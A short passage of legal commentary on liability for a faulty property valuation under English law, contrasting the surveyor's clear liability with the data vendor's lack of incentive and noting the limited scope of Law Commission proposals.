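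For the valuation, existing English law is fairly clear that the surveyor pays. That clarity helps insurers and reduces legal costs, but it gives the vendor no more reason to check its data. The Law Commission's proposals would address the first gap the Law Society identified and part of the second, but only for injury and damage to property or data.
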